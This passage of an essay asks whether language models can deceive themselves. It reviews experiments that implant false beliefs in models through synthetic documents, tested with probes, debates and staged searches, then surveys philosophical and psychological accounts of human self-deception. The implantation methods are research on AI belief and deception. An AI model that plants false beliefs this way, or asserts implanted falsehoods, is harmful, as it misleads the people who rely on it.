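Generality means that the model uses the claim where it is relevant, even when nobody mentions it. To test this with the false claim about cakes, the researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a chain of guesses), including one of how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. An oven that runs 100°F hotter should wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should give a different estimate. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet,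 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

Direct editing mostly failed these tests. Prompting and document training did well, though less so on practical tasks involving egregious claims. One technical claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices in line with the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted model and the document-trained model recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model gave the usual arguments for and against.

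The variety of the documents mattered a lot. When the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as it did after training on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in tasks and estimates. Evidently, repetition alone can teach a model to recite a claim without connecting it to the rest of what it knows.

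### Holding on to it

A model that is only following instructions to assert a falsehood could pass all the tests of generality. Tests of robustness are harder to pass this way, and the prompted model failed them. In one test, researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to common sense and what they actually believed. Asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model said the amendment had been defeated, while the document-trained model said it had passed by 52% to 48%.

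In another test, the researchers showed each model a passage containing the false claim and asked what was false in it. The prompted model identified the vote result and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, so it had evidently retained the correct result even while stating the false one. The document-trained model instead objected to a detail about whether a court was still blocking the resulting abortion ban, and repeated that the amendment had passed.

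Claude 4 Sonnet also debated each model for four turns, trying to convince it that the claim was false. The document-trained models usually maintained that the claim was true and often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. But some of Claude's arguments gave little reason to doubt the claim. In the published debate about Kansas, for example, it kept asking how such a narrow win could have had such immediate legal effects.

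A staged web search that returned an accurate account made the document-trained models give up the false claim much more often than arguments did. A staged search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original Llama, which had started with the correct one. Both kinds of model deferred to an authoritative source in front of them, so the document-trained models' giving up the claim does not show that they had never believed it.

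Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Much of this did not hold for egregious claims. One such claim was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then cut the force between them to an eighth rather than a quarter, and planets could not keep stable orbits, so the claim conflicts with a great deal of other knowledge. The model trained on it used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. This is close to what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing.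 Implanting generally worked better the higher the probability Llama assigned to a falsehood before training. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

### Looking inside

To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about what category a person, company or plant belongs to. They then applied it to the implanted claims and the corresponding truths. In models that had undergone document training, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the truth as false, except for the most egregious claims.

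The probe gave much the same result for prompted models, although these abandoned the claims when challenged. It may have been detecting what counts as true in the current conversation, which a system prompt can change. Or the prompted instance may have believed the claim until the challenge. Either way, a probe can indicate that a model believes a claim even if the model gives it up as soon as someone tells it to say what it believes. When the researchers added that instruction and applied the probe again, the reading shifted more for the prompted models than for the document-trained ones.

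They also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 topics on which they had trained nothing. To look for a direction in the activations that separated true from false across all 60 topics, they repeatedly trained a probe on 59 and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including the egregious ones, but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

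The results for the three earlier events are more telling because those claims contradicted what the model had read in pretraining. A model that accepts a false report about something it has never heard of is only misinformed. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probe caught. The probe partly tracked what is normal or expected, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

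### Belief or pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether document training only teaches a model to pretend more persistently. They instructed the original Llama to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It abandoned the claim much more often than the document-trained model did, at least for technical claims and events before the end of the training data. People also tend to stop pretending when someone could get hurt, so this is some of the best evidence in the study that the document-trained model was not just pretending.

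The researchers then began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked, the model easily recognised that documents with such warnings were unreliable, yet training on them still changed its answers. In this respect the model differs from Van Leeuwen's politician Jeff, who relied on a credible-looking report and would hardly have believed one labelled as fake.

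Another change did prevent belief. The researchers trained Llama on conversations in which the system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suspect the training changed only how the model plays a role. If they are right, a model that learns to go along with people as a performance could become very agreeable without changing its beliefs.

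### How far the beliefs resemble ordinary ones

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that their models often recalled a claim from the training documents when asked directly but did not use it when reasoning or acting in a task. Their remedy was to write documents closer to the task. For example, a model rewriting a program in TypeScript may ignore a general statement about what European regulators prefer, but use one about what those regulators require in TypeScript. Højmark and Scheurer think the problem may mainly affect smaller models.

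Slocum and colleagues may have missed some failures of this kind. When they scored practical tasks, they excluded answers that the judge found ambiguous, and the judge had instructions to treat generic answers as ambiguous. They would therefore often have excluded answers in which the model did not use the claim.

Training on documents can also change more than the intended belief. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track how an implanted claim affected other beliefs. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted as they should, but so did unrelated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always shift much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that narrow training of this kind, including training on the cake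 claim, leaves a bias towards the subject in the model's activations. This differs from ordinary human belief, since a person with a false belief about cakes is not normally thinking about cakes all the time. Using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how strongly the model seemed to believe the claim.

Experimenters who try to put a false belief into a model still have to find out whether the model holds it. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, checking an implanted belief requires much the same methods as checking any other, and the worries about role play and sensitivity to context remain. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates the work of Wang and colleagues, calls measurement the core problem because models have collections of belief-like tendencies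 instead of crisp beliefs.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a new model for every false claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of falsehoods, each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. They hoped the model would then believe any new claim placed in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief if it acted on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that met this test rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

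They also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they correspond to. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the tag contained a falsehood than when it contained a true claim, but this difference was absent in the trained model. When a user pushed back, however, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

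Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted as if the claim was true and did not mention the tag. After this training, the model cited its prompt less and held on to its claims better when challenged. But they warn that it may just have learned to stop mentioning the tag, without believing the claims any more than before.

### Documents are not approval

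The models in these experiments were trained on many documents that consistently repeated the same falsehood. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, belief typically appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Approval training instead scores a model's own answers, and an answer that pleases one user may displease the next.

Slocum and colleagues got equally good results when they changed the format of the training text to synthetic conversations and trained the model to predict both sides. Results were weaker when they trained it only on the assistant's replies, which is the standard practice. They also used conversations to implant claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on conversations with a liberal or conservative slant. The shift in the models' views was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still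 affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

In all these cases, the researchers chose the view and wrote it into the training text. Their results show that a model can hold at least some false beliefs about as firmly as it holds ordinary knowledge, and they give researchers known cases for calibrating a test of conviction. But the model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F was misinformed by its training text. The results do not show that a model would deceive itself by forming such a belief because people liked the answer.

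## What self-deception is in people

A model trained on fake documents is like a person whom someone else has misled, whereas self-deceived people mislead themselves. Philosophers disagree about how people do this, and some doubt that self-deceived people believe the false claim at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother, Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of her evidence suggests the opposite. Suppose also that Allison tells relatives how well the girl is doing, and seems to mean it. But she leaves letters from the school unopened, hurries off when a teacher mentions testing, and has started saving for a private tutor. A good account of self-deception should explain both what she says and what she does.

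### Deceiving oneself as one deceives another

In ordinary deception, one person correctly believes that a claim is false and intentionally gets another person to believe it. On the traditional model, self-deception is the same except that one person plays both parts. The model distinguishes self-deception from an honest mistake and explains why we hold people responsible for it. But it leads to two paradoxes, which *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) traces to separate assumptions.

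The static paradox comes from the assumption that a deceiver must believe the truth. Allison, as the deceiver, believes that her daughter has learning difficulties, but as the victim she believes that her daughter has none. It seems to follow that at some point she believes both, but some philosophers think nobody can believe a claim and its denial at the same time.

The dynamic paradox comes from the assumption that deceiving is intentional. People generally know what they are doing when they do it intentionally, so Allison would know that she was trying to make herself believe something false. She would find it hard to succeed, because the person she was trying to fool would know about the attempt.

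A person can sometimes avoid both paradoxes by letting time pass, although a few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false and expects to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He has intentionally deceived himself without holding both beliefs at once. Mele accepts the example but thinks it has little in common with ordinary self-deception. Allison has no time to forget, because the evidence keeps arriving while she avoids it.

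### Davidson's divided mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted both assumptions. Under his 1985 definition, a self-deceived person is motivated by her belief in an unwelcome truth, acts with the intention of producing the opposite belief, and then holds both beliefs at once. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, retell his example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has a discouraging instructor. The thought of failing again distresses Carlos, so he looks for reasons to be optimistic, such as the fact that he knows the examiner. He would have no reason to seek reassurance if he did not think he was likely to fail, so that belief has to persist while he tries to replace it.

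Davidson answers the static paradox by saying that believing two contradictory claims differs from believing a contradiction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains. Someone can believe p and believe not-p without believing "p and not-p" if something in the mind keeps the two beliefs apart. If the same boundary also separates the intention to deceive from the part of the mind that is deceived, the dynamic paradox disappears too. Davidson denied that the parts of such a mind are separate agents, but other philosophers have given the deceiving part beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

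This account fits Allison's behaviour well. Her belief that her daughter has difficulties explains the savings and the unopened letters, and her belief that her daughter is fine explains what she tells her relatives. But we have to suppose that she has an intention she is unaware of, and a boundary in her mind that nothing else about her gives us reason to expect. Amen defends Davidson in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* against two objections from John Heil: that the divided mind looks implausible once we spell out the metaphor, and that we can explain irrationality without it.

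### Biased treatment of the evidence

Mele's own explanation does without the division. He rejects both assumptions, pointing out that "deceived" often just means "mistaken", as in "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car." Nobody in that sentence knows the truth or intends to mislead. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a person S to enter self-deception by forming a belief that p:

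1. What S comes to believe, p, is false.
2. A motive biases how S handles information that bears on whether p is true, or at least seems to.
3. The biased handling causes S to form the belief, and does so by a "nondeviant" route.
4. The information S has at that point justifies believing not-p more than it justifies believing p.

"Nondeviant" excludes cases in which bias leads to a false belief only through a freak chain of events. For example, Allison might get so absorbed in explaining away a school report that she misses her train, and then believe a lie that a stranger on the next one tells her about her daughter. Mele does not think the fourth condition is necessary, because a campaign worker who hopes that her candidate isn't sexist may ask only his admirers and end up with evidence that really favours him.

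Mele's example of Beth, a 12-year-old whose father has died, shows how people can deceive themselves without intending to. She likes looking at photographs that show her father paying attention to her, and dislikes remembering the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She chooses to look at the photographs for comfort, without intending to deceive herself, and comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite.

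Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that supports the claim that motives bias how people treat evidence. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a disease whose advanced stages were associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light consumers, so heavy consumers were not simply harder to persuade. In a study where the alleged dangers were fairly mild, the difference between the women disappeared.

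People do not believe everything they want to be true, however, and some philosophers argue that only an intention can explain why desire biases belief in some cases and not in others. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, answers with a psychological theory about how people weigh possible errors. Someone testing a claim needs one level of confidence to accept it and another to reject it, and she requires more confidence for whichever conclusion would be worse to reach by mistake. Allison may accept "she's just tired" on slight evidence and want overwhelming evidence for "she needs help". Another mother with the same hopes for her child could notice the problem early because she thinks missing it would be worse than a false alarm. The theory also covers people who deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true. A jealous husband may suspect his faithful wife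 on little evidence because he thinks wrongly trusting her would be the worse mistake.

Mele would say that Allison is saving for a tutor because she suspects the truth without believing it. He treats believing a claim as having a degree of belief in it above 0.5. If Allison's degree of belief that her daughter is fine is 0.7, she believes it, but the remaining 0.3 is enough to make her dread the school's letters and put some money aside. She doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. This explanation becomes less convincing the more she does. If she had already hired the tutor and moved house to be near a specialist school, it would be hard to say that she merely suspected the truth.

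In his 2012 paper, Mele added two optional conditions for readers who wanted a stricter set. The fifth is that S consciously believes there is a significant chance that p is false. The sixth is that S acquires the belief that p through "reflective, critical reasoning" and wrongly thinks that this reasoning is properly directed. The sixth condition excludes cases like Dion Scott-Kakures's example of a hungry cat that mishears a noise as the sound of food and comes running. Hunger may have biased what the cat heard, but few people would call it self-deceived.

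### Saying it without believing it

Robert Audi holds that self-deceived people unconsciously believe the truth and sincerely avow a falsehood, without ever coming to believe the falsehood. In his example, Ann is dying of cancer and knows enough about medicine to recognise the signs. She has avoided getting a prognosis from her doctor, and she talks about recovering and discusses long-term plans. But she does so without full conviction, and often becomes depressed or anxious afterwards.

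Audi uses "sincerely" in an unusual sense. Bernard Williams defines a sincere assertion as one that expresses a belief, but Audi holds that Ann does not have the belief she professes. Still, she differs from an ordinary liar because she is unaware of believing anything else.

Tamar Gendler argues that self-deceived people pretend the falsehood is true rather than believe it. A pretence can guide much of what someone says and does, and it is less sensitive to evidence than a belief. Allison could therefore go on pretending while the letters piled up, and her savings would reflect what she really believed. Critics reply that a person who believes the truth and only pretends otherwise doesn't seem to be deceived, just avoiding the subject.

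Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández answer that Allison is deceived about herself. On their view, she believes that her daughter has learning difficulties but thinks she believes the opposite. The first belief explains the savings, and the second explains what she tells her relatives. The two don't contradict each other, because one is about her daughter and the other is about her own mind. If they are right, asking Allison what she believes won't reveal her actual belief about her daughter, even if she answers honestly, because she will report what she thinks she believes.

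*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes an incident at a gathering of doctoral students. One student, who had nothing to show for about six years of work, announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend told her she would never finish it, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have been convinced that she would finish, or she may have known better but felt compelled to say it, in which case he had spoiled the ritual.

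Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does, including what she says. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief determines how she feels afterwards. An attempt at self-deception succeeds if her experienced belief comes to match her stated belief, and fails to the extent that she discounts her own words. They argue that Mele's account cannot explain failed attempts, because a bias that leaves someone's beliefs unchanged is not a bias. They also think it cannot explain why self-deceived people get so upset when challenged, though a strong suspicion of the truth might explain some of this.

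### Failing to recognise one's own voice

Psychologists have tried to find self-deception in the laboratory. *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (Gur and Sackeim, 1979) sets out four criteria for it. The person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. Robert Trivers, who thinks self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, adopted the same definition.

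Gur and Sackeim relied on people's tendency to dislike recordings of their own voice. They played fragments of speech to 60 undergraduates and asked them to identify the speakers. Students who failed to recognise their own voice often showed the sweat-induced change in skin conductance that normally accompanies recognition. In a second experiment, also with 60 students, the researchers first had each student experience either success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. Gur and Sackeim concluded that the students had recognised the voices at some level and that their errors were motivated.

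Mele replies that a skin reaction is not a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice before the person has enough information to believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is her own. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, report almost exactly the same results with voices other than the listener's own, which suggests that the reaction may indicate only familiarity. They also offer other explanations for the effects of success and failure.

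The same objection applies when a probe classifies a statement as false while the language model outputs "true", since the signal the probe detects may not be a belief either.

A more recent study combined a similar measure with a task in which people made claims about their own performance. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* reports that skin conductance was highest when participants actively deceived someone, lowest when they told the truth, and in between when they were unsure how they had done. The researchers interpret the intermediate level as a sign of unconscious deception. But uncertainty may be mildly stressful even without any deception.

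The best evidence for two conflicting states comes from a patient whom Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied in 1994. After a stroke, he seemed unaware of anything to his left. When asked whether a target was present, he answered "no" if it was on his left, but much faster than when there was no target. A person who has seen nothing keeps searching for a while, so his quick "no" suggests that he had noticed the target. He controlled both his answer and its timing, which makes this evidence harder to dismiss than a skin response. Still, he had brain damage and no obvious motive, and noticing a target may not amount to believing that it is there.

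### Cheating on a medical test

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky describe an experiment in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, once before physical exercise and once after it. Between the trials, the experimenters falsely told them that there were two types of heart, one of which went with a longer and healthier life. They also falsely told half the students that people with the healthy type could tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half the opposite. On the second trial, the students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they thought was healthy, although changing how long they held on could not change their heart type.

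PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that, when asked afterwards, 29 students denied deliberately changing how long they kept their arms in the water and nine admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. The difference suggests that many of the denials were sincere, since students who knew they had cheated would have had little reason to trust the result. However, the 20% figure represents only about two people.

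Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use a formula to explain why anyone would cheat on their own diagnosis. The value of staying in the water for x seconds is

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

Here θ is the person's sensitivity to cold, which she cannot observe directly, and θ° is its actual value. The term u is how pleasant or painful x seconds in the water are, and v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that her sensitivity is θ. The probability p(θ | x) is how likely she thinks θ is after seeing that she lasted x seconds, and λ is how much weight she gives to good news about herself.

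Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her sensitivity is the healthy kind, and that discovering this would be worth 10 to her, while discovering the opposite would be worth 0. If lasting another ten seconds raises the probability to 70%, the expected value rises from 5 to 7. With λ at 1, she should stay in as long as the extra pain is less than 2 on the same scale. But if she realises that she lasted longer only because she was trying to, those seconds are no evidence about her heart, and the probability should go back to 50%. Tversky explained the denials in the same way, according to the Stanford University News Service, calling denying the attempt to oneself "an essential step" towards concluding that one is healthier.

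Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele accepts that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. He compares the students to a woman who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she became a successful lawyer, but who believes she just wants to be a lawyer. Her wish for their love explains what she does even if she has no belief, conscious or unconscious, about its influence. Similarly, the students only needed to want a healthy heart and to believe that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one.

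Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever produces the change must register both the student's natural tolerance and the faked one, so it manufactures evidence as well as biasing how she interprets it. "Manufactures evidence" is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't establish that she held two beliefs. If the wish for a healthy heart made the cold feel more bearable, a student would keep her arm in longer without any part of her comparing the two times.

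Later work points to a position between these two. In one experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their tolerance of pain in the direction that promised good skin, while their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that people divide their belief between two possible causes of an action, their own choice and factors outside their conscious control, and shift the balance towards whichever suits them. This should be easier when the causes are hard to tell apart. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested this in four dot-tracking experiments and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. Tversky himself later described self-deception as a failure to pass information on, like an accounting department that doesn't tell the production department everything, rather than a direct contradiction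 between two beliefs.

### What another system would need

The ordinary use of the word "self-deception" does not settle which of these accounts is right. In experiments by Isern-Mas and Hannikainen, participants treated an intention, a change of belief and a motive as sufficient for self-deception but not necessary. Most weighed several features together instead of applying a definition. It is therefore more useful to ask which of these features a system such as a language model could have than whether it could "really" deceive itself.

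A system could have two conflicting states without having any desires. The model that learned an inverse-cube law of gravity came close, because it used the law to solve problems but could still spot the error in someone else's text. But Davidson's account requires both states to belong to one believer. If a network represents Canberra as Australia's capital while the character it is playing believes the capital is Sydney, this is more like one person deceiving another. Mele raises the same doubt about people with multiple personalities.

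A model can avow one thing and act on another without felt desires. For example, it might insist that Australia's capital is Sydney but, when asked to book a flight to the capital, book one to Canberra. A liar could do the same, so this split is not enough for self-deception. Funkhouser and Fernández hold that self-deception also requires a false belief about one's own beliefs, so the model would need some way of representing what it believes. Researchers would have to test for that false belief separately, because the model's answer to "Do you really believe this?" is part of the avowal.

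For Mele, to intend something is to be settled on a plan, which does not require feelings. A language agent with a written memory could in principle copy Ike by saving a false sentence for a later conversation in which it had no record that the sentence was false. It is unclear whether current models are ever settled on a plan in this sense, or whether the instance that wrote the sentence and the one that read it would be the same self.

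All these accounts need either an intention or a motive, and the motive is the hardest to identify in a machine. Mele's examples involve hopes and fears. In the theory about the consequences of errors, though, a desire makes a person demand more evidence for one conclusion than for another, and a system could do that without feeling anything. But some biases have no motive behind them. For example, people tend to overestimate how many English words begin with "r", compared with words that have "r" in third place, because words that begin with it come to mind more easily. A model whose training made it agree too readily might be biased in that way, without having anything that works like a desire.

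Kunda's results suggest a way to test whether a bias is motivated. Her readers' bias depended on what was at stake for them and disappeared when the threat was mild. If a model's reading of the same evidence became more biased as more approval depended on the answer, the model would have something that functions as a motive. If the bias stayed the same whatever the stakes, it would be closer to an unmotivated error, like the mistake about words beginning with "r".

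*Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a reply to Mele, objects that nobody can apply his conditions for self-deception to real people with certainty. We cannot give Allison the same letters from the school again and take away her hopes for her daughter, but researchers can give a model the same evidence again and change only what depends on the answer.

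## Whether believing a claim helps one persuade others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested why self-deception might have survived natural selection, even though people who believe something false will eventually act on it. If animals gain by deceiving one another, he reasoned, "there must be strong selection to spot deception". That should in turn favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives, because they can't give away what they don't know.

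Von Hippel and Trivers turned this remark into a full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that believing one's own falsehood has three advantages over lying, the main one being that a believer shows fewer signs of deceit. A liar may look nervous, seem too controlled, or show the strain of thinking hard, which Trivers considers the most revealing of the three signs.

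The second advantage is that a believer avoids the effort of lying. A liar has to remember both the truth and the story, and keep the two apart. In an experiment described in Scientific American, people took an average of 6.5 seconds to start speaking before lying and 4.6 seconds before telling the truth.

The third is that a believer may be punished less if the falsehood comes out, since people tend to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers also apply the theory to people who overrate themselves and can therefore show more confidence than is justified.

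### When conviction pays

These advantages have to outweigh the harm a false belief does to the person who holds it. Let d₁ be the chance that an audience catches someone who knows the claim is false, and d₂ the chance that it catches someone who believes the claim. If P is the penalty for getting caught and C is what the believer can expect to lose by acting on the false belief, then on the first advantage alone conviction pays better than lying when

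(d₁ − d₂) × P > C.

In an example with invented numbers, a man selling a car with a failing gearbox tells buyers that the gearbox is sound. Buyers have a 30% chance of catching him if he knows the truth and a 10% chance if he believes what he says. Getting caught costs him €1,000 in lost business, so believing his own claim saves him an expected 0.2 × €1,000 = €200. But he also drives the car until he sells it, and believing that the gearbox is fine exposes him to an expected €150 in breakdowns, which leaves him €50 ahead on average.

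If he was about to drive the car across the Alps, the expected cost might be €600, and he would do better to lie. He would also do better to lie if buyers were bad at spotting liars. If they had only a 12% chance of catching him when he knew the truth, believing his own claim would save him just €20.

The other two advantages make conviction more attractive. Suppose buyers who discover an honest mistake cost the seller only €400, and not having to keep up a pretence is worth €20 to him. A knowing lie then has an expected penalty of €300 and an honest mistake one of €40, so conviction is worth €260 + €20 = €280. The seller does not have to calculate any of this. According to the theory, people whose beliefs tended to shift when it benefited them left more descendants. The inequality compares conviction only with lying, and telling buyers about the gearbox might be better than either.

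Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, explains why the theory requires someone else to persuade. If you check the thermometer every morning and always dress too warmly, you could adjust it to read five degrees too high or change your rule about when to put on a sweater. Changing the rule is better because you also use the thermometer to decide whether to bring in your potted plants, and with a false reading you might leave them out to freeze. Adjusting the information affects every decision that relies on it, so C in the inequality grows with the number of decisions a belief guides.

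For the same reason, Pinker rejects the popular idea that people are overconfident because it motivates them. Someone facing a worthwhile venture with a 35% chance of success only needs to be willing to act at those odds, not to believe that the chance is 70%. But if she has to convince an investor who can read her face, believing the chance is 70% might help her in a way that being more willing to act would not.

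Pinker also holds that self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate. The inaccurate one impresses other people, and the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. Von Hippel and Trivers similarly propose that conscious memories and attitudes are separate from unconscious ones, and automatic processes from controlled ones. This separation would reduce C, since the seller might talk sincerely about his gearbox and still find himself avoiding long drives. Mele's account of self-deception, by contrast, requires only one belief and a motive that biases it.

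### An intelligence test with a job interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to have to persuade someone. They gave 288 participants in Munich ten minutes to solve up to 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and put them in anonymous groups of four. They then told half, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half, the control group, did not yet know about the interviews.

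Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. The researchers stressed that nobody else would see the answer, and they offered a €3 prize that participants had the best chance of winning if they answered honestly. Contestants gave an average of 62.0% and the control group 57.8%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is small (0.23 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It loses significance if one member of the control group, who answered 5%, is left out. But a follow-up with 400 new participants found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

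Because participants answered privately and were paid for accuracy, their answers are better evidence of belief than a boast to an interviewer would be. But the payment was a weak deterrent to small exaggerations. Under the payment method used, an error of e in the stated probability lowers the chance of winning by about e²/2, so overstating it by four percentage points cost a participant roughly a quarter of a cent on average. Participants therefore had little to lose by deceiving themselves, and the inequality implies that self-deception is most likely under that condition. The experiment cannot show whether they would have deceived themselves if a false belief had cost them a lot of money.

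The second stage tested whether confidence helps people persuade others. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two virtual urns. The urn for contestants in the top two had 15 black balls out of 20, and the urn for the others had 15 red balls out of 20. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time. Two contestants who had done equally well could differ in confidence by luck alone, which let the researchers separate the effect of confidence from those of ability and personality.

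In the interviews, each contestant said one sentence giving the probability that they were in the top two, and they could name any number. The employers, who came from the control group and earned money for judging accurately, had a few seconds to study each contestant's face and body language. A contestant whose private confidence was one percentage point higher because of the ball got an evaluation 0.32 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Controlling for the announced number reduced this only to 0.29, so something other than the number seems to have affected the employers, as Trivers would expect.

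Both effects are modest. If we multiply them, the extra confidence from expecting to persuade someone would have raised a contestant's evaluation by only one or two points out of 100.

The theory also implies that conviction should help more when the audience is good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by giving some employers a three-minute tutorial on lie detection. The trained employers appeared to recognise ability and ignore private confidence, contrary to the theory's prediction. But because of a randomisation error, very few of the contestants they interviewed had received misleading feedback, so these results are hard to interpret.

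### Looking for convenient evidence

People can also convince themselves by choosing what to find out. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to persuade others that a man named Mark was or was not likeable. They first watched videos of Mark behaving well or badly, and could stop whenever they chose. As Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports, those paid to praise him stopped sooner if the flattering videos came first. They formed a better opinion of him, and other people found their essays more convincing. Those paid to criticise him showed the reverse pattern. Von Hippel described this to Scientific American as people convincing themselves and then convincing others.

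The last step, from belief to persuasion, has the weakest support. Participants who saw mostly flattering videos had a higher opinion of Mark, but they also had more good stories to tell about him and fewer bad ones to leave out. That alone might have made their essays more convincing, whatever they believed. The experiment also doesn't show the two representations that Pinker requires, because someone who stops watching early has no accurate picture of Mark to hide.

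In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) combined features of both experiments. They paid some participants to judge their own performance on a test accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well, and varied how much participants could find out about their results. Those who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could look for information, they tended to do so in ways that brought good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. This supports Schwardmann and van der Weele's findings with a different design, though von Hippel worked on both this study and the one about Mark.

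Debating competitions provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because the organisers assign sides at random. In 2022, Schwardmann and colleagues reported that debaters came to think better of the motion they had to defend and were more inclined to believe factual claims that supported it. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the same data without collecting more, allowing for debaters' prior beliefs and differences between teams, and all the findings held up. These findings do not show that the shift in belief helped anyone win. Thinking of arguments for one side while preparing a case could be enough to change a person's mind.

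Research on related kinds of self-persuasion has had less success. Using a larger sample, Verrina (2025) closely repeated a 2015 experiment on whether people adopt convenient beliefs about others and did not find the effect. If anything, the beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate a classic cognitive dissonance procedure. Researchers induce people to argue against their own opinion, which is supposed to bring them closer to the view they argued for. Neither experiment tested whether conviction makes people persuasive, so these failures don't refute Trivers, but they do suggest caution about a small effect that only a few laboratories have measured.

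### Does conviction have to be real?

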